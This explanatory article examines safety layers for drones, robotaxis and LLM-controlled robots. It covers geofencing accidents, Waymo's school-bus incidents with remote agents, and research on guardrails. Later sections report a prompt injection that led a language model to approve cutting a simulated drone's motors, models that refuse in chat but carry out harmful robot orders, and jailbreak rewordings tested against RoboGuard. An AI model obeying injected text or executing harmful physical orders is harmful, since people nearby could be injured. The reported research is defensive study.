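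The drone stopped a little before the border of the no-fly zone, because its position estimate is never exact and it can't stop instantly. This buffer was about 20 metres wide, according to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a 2021 accident in Georgia by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. A pilot was demonstrating the drone to a sheriff's office next to a prison, unaware of the no-fly zone around it. Before take-off, the pilot set the drone's home point inside the buffer, and the system allowed this. Seven minutes later, the pilot told the drone to return home. It flew back to the edge of the buffer, 17 metres from home, and hovered over a parked vehicle, about two metres above the ground.

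Two protective functions now conflicted. The return function directed the drone to a point that the geofence prevented it from reaching, and the vehicle underneath prevented an automatic landing. The pilot could have landed by hand after leaving return mode. The pilot did leave it four times but switched it back on within seconds each time, and in return mode the drone did not respond to the controls. The pilot then grabbed the landing gear and tried to pull out the batteries, and a propeller seriously injured the pilot's hand.

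The NTSB named the decision to hold the drone as the probable cause and poor planning as a contributing factor. But the software could have prevented the situation by checking before take-off that the drone could return to its home point.

### From a block to a warning

DJI made the change in Britain and several EU countries from January 2024 and in the United States on 13 January 2025. In the US announcement, DJI (2025) said former no-fly zones would become "enhanced warning zones", in which the app alerts the pilot but does not stop the drone. On 17 November 2025, DJI extended this to all its remaining markets, starting with consumer and enterprise drones. It planned to close the unlocking service in early 2026.

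DJI mainly argues that operators should have control because they bear the legal responsibility. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed to Hunterbrook that it doesn't require geofencing. In a later defence of the change, DJI added two practical arguments. First, pilots could often get instant official approval to fly near an airport through an automated FAA service, but then had to wait for DJI to review a separate application by hand. DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports that this took hours or days, which is too long for a police or rescue team. Second, DJI's zones around airports followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map.

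These are good reasons to change the geofence, but not necessarily to remove the block. DJI could have kept the block, used the FAA's map as it now does for the warnings, and let an official approval unlock the drone automatically. This would have been harder in countries without an electronic approval service, and it would still have stopped a rescue team that had no time to request approval. An override button would let that team fly, but careless pilots could use it too.

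Critics argue that a warning gives too little protection. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, wrote of "substantial evidence" that geofencing contributed significantly to aviation safety. A warning works only if the pilot notices it and takes it seriously. In the Georgia accident, the app displayed a warning about the restricted zone, but the pilot reported never seeing one.

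A warning won't stop a malicious pilot, but the old block may not have done much to stop one either. DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, told NBC 7 San Diego (*Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*) that people with bad intentions would have disabled the geofence anyway. DJI points instead to Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone much as a licence plate identifies a car. Remote ID helps the authorities find a pilot, usually after the drone has entered the zone, and Engadget notes that pilots can turn it off on drones under 250 grams.

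The dispute is therefore mostly about pilots who are careless or don't know the rules. The block stopped them, but it also stopped people who had permission. DJI says there was no evidence of increased risk after the change in Europe, but it cites no figures, and neither do Schulman's posts as quoted. To find out whether the change increased risk, someone would have to compare incursions per flight before and after it.

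### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, a DJI drone hit a plane that was fighting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The US change took effect four days later, so it cannot have caused the collision.

The pilot launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). It flew at least 2.5 kilometres towards the fire, and the pilot lost sight of it. Temporary FAA restrictions prohibited drone flights in the area. The collision made a hole of about 8 by 15 centimetres in the plane's left wing. The plane landed safely, but all aerial firefighting stopped for 30 minutes, NBC 7 San Diego reports. A judge later sentenced the pilot to two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, according to Courthouse News.

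The case is more informative about the weaknesses of the old geofence. The pilot's lawyers planned to argue mitigating factors, according to PetaPixel's *Drone Pilot Who Flew Into Firefighting Airplane Attempts to Avoid Prison* (2025), and in a statement they named the pilot's reliance on the geofence, and its failure, as one of them. The published accounts don't establish why the drone didn't stop. One possible reason is that a drone receives a new temporary restriction only if the app has been online to download it, which Hunterbrook Media mentions as a general limitation. The new warnings also depend on downloaded data, so they may fail in the same way.

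If the lawyers were right, the geofence did some harm because it was nearly reliable. A pilot who is used to a drone that stops at every boundary may assume that any flight it doesn't block is allowed.

Officials counted 168 drone incursions over the Palisades and Eaton fires within a few days, compared with 125 over California wildfires from 2018 to 2024. All of these incursions came before the US change. Given DJI's market share, many of the drones were probably DJI's, so the geofence evidently let many flights through. But the counts don't include the flights it prevented, so they can't show that it was useless.

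### A fence with a proof

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have shown how to prove that a drone stays inside a fence without verifying all of its software. In de Niza, Andersson and Moreno's *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a small program called an enforcer checks every movement command. It passes on commands that keep the drone inside the fence and replaces any others with a safe command, such as hovering.

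A drone inside the fence may already be moving too fast to stop, like the car heading for a wall, so the enforcer keeps it within a smaller safe set. Let μ(s) be the set of commands that the enforcer permits in state s, all of which keep the drone in this smaller set. For an incoming command α, the enforcer's output is

α if α is in μ(s), and otherwise any command from μ(s).

For a rectangular fence, the enforcer steps in when the distance to the nearest side is at most

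δP + δB.

Here δP is the furthest the drone can fly before the next check, and δB is the furthest it can still travel towards the fence after the correction begins. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and has a check every tenth of a second. Then δP is 1 metre and δB is 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres, so the enforcer has to act 11 metres from the fence. With one check per second, it would have to act at 20 metres. (The figures are illustrative.)

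Like the surveillance drone's shield, the enforcer does not account for the camera's view. In the rectangular example, it picks a heading away from the fence, even if hovering at the edge would let the operator film something just outside.

A safe command must also arrive in time. If the unverified software gets stuck in a loop, the drone keeps following its last command while the enforcer waits for a new one. De Niza and colleagues therefore add a second enforcer, which reserves a little computing time at the end of each period and sends a hover command if no other command has arrived by then. The designer still has to decide how to handle the late command when it arrives, because the software calculated it from an old position.

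They tested this indoors with a toy-sized drone that a person flew with a game controller while six cameras tracked its position. The program that evaluated the fence rule was sometimes too slow, and the second enforcer then kept the drone inside the fence by making it hover, so the time limit was necessary. But a laboratory has no wind, and hovering is a safe substitute only if the drone can hold its position.

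### When hovering fails

On 14 July 2023, a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne lost 427 of its 500 drones in the water. An early account, TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, blamed a technical glitch and said that as many as 440 drones had attempted emergency landings in the Yarra River. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official investigation, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), instead found that the wind was stronger than the drones could withstand.

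The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. The wind reached this limit ten seconds after the launch command and rose to 9.9 ten seconds later. The swarm still set off over the harbour as programmed, where the wind rose to 18.5 metres per second. Drones drifted out of position and collided. The pilot ordered the swarm to hover, and the command reached every drone still connected. Less than a minute later, the ground station started to lose contact with almost 400 of them.

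The last recorded mode for most of those drones was the hover that the pilot had ordered, not landing. Even with their motors at full power, they could not hold their position or produce enough lift, and they sank into the harbour. The ATSB is not entirely consistent about this. Its summary says that failsafe modes led to most of the losses, but the recording shows no such change of mode for most of the drones, and the manufacturer's analysis also attributes their descent to insufficient lift.

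The pilot had other options, but each had its own problem.

| Fallback action | Problem in Melbourne |
|---|---|
| Hover | The motors could not hold the drones against the wind |
| Return to the launch site | The drones had no sensors to avoid each other, so a mass return would probably have caused collisions |
| Land on the spot | Once the show had begun to move, there was water below |
| Switch off the motors | The drones would fall, which is safe for people only if nobody is underneath |

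The geofence used two of these in sequence. A drone that crossed the boundary turned back automatically, and if it remained outside, its motors shut down. At least 11 drones crossed the boundary. The shutdown relied on an exclusion zone around the show, which the operator sized by assuming that the wind would stay within the limit. The operator's table required about 70 metres for a show of this height, but the actual zone was 47 to 54 metres wide. The ATSB calculated that at twice the permitted wind speed, it should have been more than 100 metres. So the wind that made hovering impossible could also have carried a falling drone beyond the area that was clear of people. Nobody was hurt, according to TII.

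A verified enforcer would not have solved this by substituting a hover. Suppose a drone has a top airspeed of 15 metres per second, and an 18.5 metre per second wind is blowing towards the fence. Even flying into the wind at full power, the drone drifts towards the fence at 3.5 metres per second and crosses a 20-metre buffer in about six seconds. If the wind lasts, the drone will eventually cross a buffer of any width. The enforcer's proof applies only to the modelled drone, and in this wind the real drone no longer behaves like the model.

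The safety layer should therefore have checked whether hovering would still work, and stopped the show while the drones were over the launch site. The ground station already estimated the wind from the drones' tilt and motor speeds and displayed it in a corner of the screen, but it gave no alarm when the wind exceeded the limit. A software update had added this feature, and neither pilot knew about it. Both said they would have ended the show if they had noticed. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an alarm. The operator now sends up a single drone to measure the wind before a show, and has set several points during the launch at which the crew can still cancel the show.

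### Commands that the operator did not mean

The investigators also considered whether someone had taken over the swarm. The drones' positions on the pilot's screen matched security-camera footage, which ruled out false satellite signals. The only mode changes they found were ordered by the pilot or triggered by the drones' own software. The commands in Melbourne were genuine, but a drone in flight has to accept or reject a command before investigators can check it.

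The standard protection against forged commands is authentication, a cryptographic check that a message comes from a sender with the right key and that nobody has altered it on the way. This stops a stranger with a radio, but not an attacker who controls the ground station or a disgruntled employee with legitimate access, because their harmful commands are properly signed.

Checking the content of each command is also harder than it seems. MAVLink, the most common language for commands to small drones, defines more than 300 commands, and many autopilots check only that a command has the right form and that its values lie within a permitted range. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, describe three kinds of harm that such checks can miss:

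- A value may be within its own range but dangerous in combination with other settings.
- A command may be right in one situation and wrong in another. Opening the parachute can save a falling drone but endanger a climbing one.
- A series of messages may be harmful although each message is acceptable alone.

The last kind has happened without an attacker. After some failed attempts to upload a flight plan, a pilot sent a new one. The drone began to follow it but then reverted to parts of the old plan, which were still in its memory. A system that looks for abnormal movement would probably have missed the error, because the drone was flying normally, though to the wrong places.

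Amorim and colleagues combine a command monitor with software isolation. The monitor passes on only commands that comply with rules about order, values and the state of the drone. To stop an attacker who takes over the drone's network software from bypassing the monitor, they separate that software from the autopilot with seL4, a small operating-system core mathematically proven to keep isolated programs from interfering with each other. The monitor is still needed because isolation alone would let a well-formed but harmful command through.

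The team tried one attack of each of the three kinds in simulation, and the monitor detected them all. The table shows the average message delay and memory use with two common autopilots.

| Autopilot | Ordinary Linux | With isolation | With isolation and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | 3.4 ms, 39 MB | 3.8 ms, 71 MB | 4.1 ms, 85 MB |
| PX4 | 1.0 ms, 90 MB | 6.7 ms, 121 MB | 6.9 ms, 135 MB |

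The monitor itself adds only a quarter of a millisecond and 14 megabytes. Most of the overhead comes from the isolation, and the team says the drone remained easy to control. But the detection result is modest, because the researchers wrote rules for three attacks they already knew and then checked that the rules worked. An attack that no rule covers would get through. The researchers also do not report how often the monitor blocks legitimate commands.

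The monitor would block some commands that a pilot has good reason to give. A skilled pilot might open the parachute when the rules forbid it, to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. Amorim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that engineers adjust the rules to their operators' experience. When the monitor blocks a command, the drone continues what it was doing, in this case flying into the obstacle. Discarding a command is therefore also a fallback action, and it can be as unsafe as hovering in a storm.

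*From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the monitor that cuts the delay per message from 57 to 13 microseconds, nine of which come from the surrounding test software. This version so far covers only the uploading of flight plans, and the team has not yet proved that it accepts only the message sequences its rules allow.

### Asking for confirmation

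A system could also ask the sender to confirm a dangerous command, but this fails if an attacker has manipulated the sender. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, tested this kind of confirmation on drones that take their commands from a language model. Before cutting the motors in flight, their server described the consequences to the model and asked it to return a one-time code, without showing the request to a person. The researchers planted a false instruction in the text that the model was reading. A model that followed the instruction also returned the code, and the server cut the simulated drone's motors.

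The server's geofence did better because the model could not influence it. In 110 trials with a mission that would have crossed the boundary, the models declined 48 times, and the server blocked the commands in the other 62. However, a geofence only checks where the drone goes. It would not block a command to cut the motors inside the permitted area, so a drone needs other checks for harmful commands there. The safety layer itself also had errors, including an altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the geofence.

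Building the monitor as a separate circuit is one way to protect it from tampering. Virginia Tech's *Trusted Real-Time Discrimination and Override of Unsanctioned UAV Behavior* describes a project on such monitors, which would override a drone under the control of malware or a "rogue operator". Hardware is harder to compromise than software, but the monitor still has to recognise a rogue operator. A rescue pilot entering a closed area and an intruder at a hijacked ground station may send exactly the same commands, so the monitor must either stop both or use other evidence, such as an official approval for that flight.

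## Robotaxis that ask a remote human

A robotaxi carries passengers without a driver. The passenger chooses a destination, and the car's automated driving system plans the route, steers and brakes. If the system can't determine how to proceed, it can stop and send a question to a person in a distant office, unlike the monitors on small drones, which check commands they didn't request.

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, correctly stopped for a school bus. A remote worker gave a wrong answer to the car's question, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. Unlike the surveillance drone, whose shield overruled an operator's order that broke a rule, the car was obeying the rule until the human's answer led it to break it.

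### Advice from a distance

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. The car sends a request, and a human agent reviews it and replies while the car keeps control of the driving. Agents' tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They can also tell the car that a lane is closed or ask it to use a particular lane, according to a Waymo statement quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention When Needed Feels Needlessly Alarmist*.

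Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). This is possible only because the agents don't watch the cars continuously. Waymo's letter to US senator Edward Markey (2026) explains that an agent answers one request and then returns to a pool to wait for the next, which may come from any car. A reply takes seconds on average, and the car resolves most requests before an agent answers. The agent therefore knows much less about the trip than a drone operator who has followed a mission from the start.

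Network delay matters far more when a remote person steers and brakes the car than when they only answer its questions. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American offices and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, so a remote driver would be steering by an outdated picture. The same delay has almost no effect on a car that is stopped while it waits for an answer.

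Markey had asked seven companies about their remote workers. The table shows how five of them describe the arrangement in their replies.

| Company | What the remote worker may do | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Follows advice only if it finds a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve one the car proposes | Validates the suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it |
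| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Determines whether and how to follow the guidance |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Can reject the suggestion |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or, as a last resort, drive the car | Limits remote driving to 10 mph |

Remote driving lets Tesla move a stranded car without sending anyone to it, but it also exposes the car directly to the remote driver's mistakes. In Houston, a remote operator drove a Tesla onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

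### What the car can reject

Waymo says its agents give advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". The letter to Markey says that the car should refuse any suggested path that is unsafe under current conditions, and that Waymo tests this with every software release. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it.

The cyclist example works because the car can compare the suggested path with what its sensors detect. A factual question is harder because the car asks it when it can't determine the answer from its own sensors. If an agent says that a bus's signals are off, the car can reject this only if the designers have given its earlier evidence enough weight to contradict a person. Designers who allow the car to reject answers therefore also need to specify when it should do so.

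### The school bus in Austin

According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students at about 7:55 on a clear morning. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, with no barrier between them. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing these signals and remain stopped.

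The Waymo, heading east with nobody on board, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

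The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures. Neither seems a likely explanation, because Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and a typical delay of a fraction of a second would make little difference when the car had been standing while others drove past.

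The question itself may have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean either that it was some other vehicle or that its lights were off. The agent may also have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading. Waymo measures its agents' handling time as well as their accuracy, which could encourage quick answers. These explanations are speculation until the NTSB publishes what the agent saw.

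In effect, the agent's answer cancelled a correct safety action. A pilot who cancels a ground-collision recovery has to press a switch and knows what it does, whereas the agent only answered a question about a bus. The prompt, as the NTSB quotes it, did not include a warning that "No" would send the car past the stop arms. With that warning, the agent might have looked again.

Markey's report argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that Waymo's car failed to reject one wrong answer, but the car may still have been able to reject a path that led into a pedestrian, because its collision avoidance does not depend on the agent's answer.

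Even a car that is good at avoiding collisions should still wait for a stopped school bus. The law makes drivers stop because a child may step out from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor a camera can see them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision eleven days later in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The car had been travelling at 17 mph, and Waymo says it braked to under 6 mph before the impact. The girl reported minor injuries. No school bus was involved, but the collision shows how little time even a quick system has to react when a child appears from behind a vehicle.

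### What an independent check could have known

The car had enough evidence to stop for the bus and ask a remote agent about its signals. An independent check could have combined that evidence with the agent's answer instead of letting the answer replace it.

Suppose the car estimates from its camera images that there is an 80% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are active in 800, and the agent wrongly says "no" in 16 of those. In the other 200, the signals are off, and the agent correctly says "no" in 196. After a "no", the probability that the signals are active is therefore 16/212, or 7.5%. The table gives the results for other starting probabilities.

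| Probability of active signals, from the cameras | After one "no" | After a second, independent "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8% |

If driving past an active stop arm is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the probability of active signals is below about 1%. One "no" is never enough in these examples, but two are. (The figures are illustrative. Waymo does not publish its agents' error rate.)

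The calculation assumes that the second agent's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Two people who look at the same poor picture may well make the same mistake, so evidence from another source would be better. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman suggests using the bus positions that online tracking apps already publish. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* appears alongside news of a product that warns approaching drivers when a bus with a transponder has stopped. Such a warning would be a good reason to reject a "no", but some buses might not have a transponder, so the lack of a warning would not be a good reason to accept one.

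Four other drivers had passed the bus before the agent answered, so a check that relied on their behaviour would have supported the mistake.

### When the human is right

A check that rejected every "no" would prevent 16 illegal passes in the example with a starting probability of 80%, but it would also make the car wait needlessly 196 times, or about 12 times for each pass prevented. These waits may be acceptable at a school bus, where they normally end when the bus drives off. But if the bus has broken down with its stop arm out, the car and the traffic behind it could wait for hours.

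At roadworks, a robotaxi often can't proceed without a human's answer. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends remote assistance, describes a construction zone where some cones are out of line and others have fallen over, making it unclear which lane is closed. A car that relied only on its own interpretation might stay there until someone rearranged the cones.

The designer could therefore give the car's evidence more weight where a wrong answer could kill someone and waiting does little harm. At a school bus, the car could ignore a "no" for as long as its cameras detect an extended stop arm. If the bus still hasn't moved after a few minutes, the car could ask a more senior agent or turn round. At the roadworks, it could accept the first answer and proceed slowly, with its collision avoidance still working.

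### The recall and what followed

Waymo's cars had also stopped correctly and then driven on without any wrong answer from a remote agent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car stopped at a school bus, then drove around its front, close to students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm.

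Waymo recalled the software that December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces the problem to features that keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 had changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the system sometimes classified one of its cars waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on. Two rules conflicted, like those that NASA's "moral compass" ranks, and the software prioritised the wrong one.

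Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that waiting for a school bus took priority. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. But reordering two rules inside the car would not necessarily protect it from a remote agent's wrong answer, and the January incident came after the update. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what role remote assistance played and how the car or an agent decided that it could pass a stopped bus.

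The Austin school district reported at least 19 violations in the autumn of 2025, five of them after an earlier update. It asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was fixed, but Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). A pause would have inconvenienced passengers for a few hours a day, but it would also have protected against violations whose causes nobody had yet identified, including wrong answers from agents.

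In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period after it was much longer, so this isn't evidence that the update made things worse. But a complete fix should have left few incidents. NHTSA has yet to determine their causes, so it is unclear how many involved a wrong answer from an agent.

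Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but a citation depends on someone noticing the violation. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras that record passing vehicles.

Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Humans often break these rules too, as the other five drivers on East Oltorf Street did. A fair comparison requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and NHTSA has asked Waymo how many such encounters its cars have had.

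### How much the cars depend on people

*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that the distinction between advice and driving matters less than whether the car and its remote assistant are safe together. Outsiders can't easily judge that combined safety. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars receive human help.

The number of agents is weak evidence of how often Waymo's cars ask for help. The cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. If an answer takes 20 seconds, an agent can give 180 in an hour, which is enough for about one question every two miles. The cars may ask far less often than that, but the number of agents alone doesn't rule out frequent requests.

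Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced legislation on where remote workers may be located, what qualifications they need, how much delay is allowed and what companies must report. Limits on location or delay would probably not have prevented the mistake in Austin, since the agent was in Michigan. Reporting could be more useful if it covered wrong answers and how often cars rejected them.

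### When stopping is the hazard

A stopped car can be dangerous, as hovering was for the drones in Melbourne. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars wait for an answer.

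At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service an hour later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more where they needed outside help to proceed. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic as well as those at dark lights. Walford reports nearly 1,600 stalled cars, mistaking stops for cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand.

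A shared pool of agents works well as long as cars need help at different times. A power cut makes many of them ask the same question at once. Suppose the agents can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait two minutes. (These figures are illustrative.)

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that fewer cars need to send one. This is sensible because one decision can replace hundreds of identical answers. But a mistake in that decision could affect hundreds of cars, so it deserves a more careful check than an answer to one car.

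Obstruction can do much more harm at the scene of an emergency. School Bus Fleet reports that a police officer at a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, and that emergency workers intervened in at least six similar incidents. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions. It summoned the companies to meetings that month to present their solutions. The letter doesn't name any companies or give the number of incidents, so it can't show how common the problem is.

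NHTSA's complaint covers two opposite errors, driving into an emergency scene instead of stopping and blocking an ambulance instead of moving. Making cars more cautious would reduce the first error but could increase the second. Waymo made the opposite adjustment, and features meant to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles sent them past stopped school buses.

Remote assistance helps only if the car asks for it. A car whose software doesn't recognise flares or smoke as unusual may drive on without asking, and no agent is watching. If the car asks, it needs a safe place to wait. Aurora says its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, when nobody answers, and Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose their connection. In San Francisco the connection worked but the answers were late, and some cars stayed at the junctions. With a time limit, the car could treat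 a late answer like a lost connection and look for a place to pull over.

If there is no such place, or the car can't find a way out, a person has to move it. Tesla's remote drivers could do this without taking a police officer away from an emergency. They can make mistakes, as in the Houston collision, but a mistake at 2 mph may be less dangerous than leaving an ambulance blocked.

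## Robots that take orders in ordinary language

A robotaxi passenger picks a destination on a map, but someone who tells a household robot to tidy the living room leaves the robot to work out what counts as tidy, which objects to move and where to put them. In many recent robots, a large language model does this. It receives the order and a description of the surroundings, then writes a plan using actions the robot can perform, such as going to a place or inspecting an object.

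The surveillance drone's shield would not work for a household robot. The drone's designers had a numbered map and six exact rules, but a household robot's map changes whenever someone moves a chair. The robot also makes a new plan for each order, so engineers can't test the plan in advance. Whether a step is dangerous depends on what is around the robot. Standing in a doorway is usually harmless, but during a fire alarm the robot could block people's way out. The rule "do not harm anyone" covers both situations, but a program can check it only after it has been translated into statements about particular doors and people.

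### Refusing in text, complying on a robot

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven recent models would also refuse five harmful orders by themselves when planning a robot's actions. One order is openly violent, although the target is a doll. The others sound ordinary and are dangerous only because of the objects involved. For example, the robot has to put a can on a burner, and the can contains compressed air.

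When a user asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the requests. When the same models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on the type of command they could give. On the physical robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials when they commanded the gripper's position and in 41% of 252 trials when they commanded the joints. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every request in text and none on the physical robot.

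With a list of the objects, the models refused the burner order in 51 of 70 text conversations in which they planned for a robot, but never when they controlled the simulated arms with the same list. A lack of information therefore does not explain the gap. On the physical robot, they complied with this order in 174 trials, and the transcripts contain no mention of pressure, explosion or flammability.

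Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the physical robot came after the task had begun, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already visible in the first camera image. The models apparently check for danger at the start and rarely afterwards. The study used a single wording for each order, and a language model labelled the simulated results, so the exact percentages could change. But a drop this large is a good reason not to rely on the planner's own refusals.

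### From general rules to constraints on a map

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a separate check on the robot's planner. RoboGuard uses a language model to interpret the rules and formal logic to enforce them.

Before the robot starts, the designer writes general rules in plain language and lists the actions the robot can perform. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. During operation, a protected language model receives these rules and the robot's current map, which lists the regions the robot can drive to and the objects it can reach from each region.

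The model that writes the constraints never receives the user's order, so an attacker's cleverly worded request may mislead the planner but can't influence that model.

The protected model writes its constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "always", F means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". One of the harmless orders in the experiments was "Is the door closed? Go check then return." Suppose the robot is at a desk, the door is next to a doorway, and a person is standing in the corridor beyond. Following the pattern of the published examples, the protected model might write these constraints:

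| General rule | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm anyone | G ¬goto(corridor) | Never drive to the corridor, where a person is standing |
| Do not harm anyone | G (goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway)) | If you go to the doorway, leave it eventually |
| Respect privacy | G ¬inspect(person) | Never inspect the person |

The planner, which does receive the order, produces a plan to go to the doorway, inspect the door, return to the desk and give the answer. A second stage turns the constraints into an automaton, like those used for the drone's rules, and checks the plan against it one action at a time. No action breaks a constraint and the plan ends in a permitted state, so the robot carries it out unchanged.

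Suppose the planner instead proposes inspecting the door from the corridor, which breaks the first constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the second stage as following the proposed plan as closely as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns the plan only if all of it satisfies the constraints. Otherwise it returns the constraints alone, which a robot can meet by standing still. If it does, the door goes unchecked, even though the robot could have inspected it safely from the doorway. A shield with minimum deviation would have replaced only the forbidden step, whereas RoboGuard relies on the planner to propose another route.

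The protected model updates the constraints when the map changes. In one test, an attacker ordered the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot's camera detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

### Unsafe plans and ordinary tasks

The researchers wrote 70 orders to do something harmful, such as block an emergency exit, enter a restricted area or secretly watch someone. They tried each order in three simulated settings, giving 210 trials for each way of presenting the orders. The table shows how often the robot's plan was harmful.

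| How the attacker presented the order | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Inside a fixed misleading story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Reworded automatically to mislead the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Reworded using RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| Reworded using its decisions and the map | – | 2.9% |
| Reworded using its decisions and constraints | – | 3.8% |
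| Reworded using all of these | – | 5.2% |

Even an attacker who could see everything inside RoboGuard rarely succeeded. In tests based on 35 harmful orders, run on a wheeled robot in a real building, automatically reworded orders always succeeded without RoboGuard and never with it.

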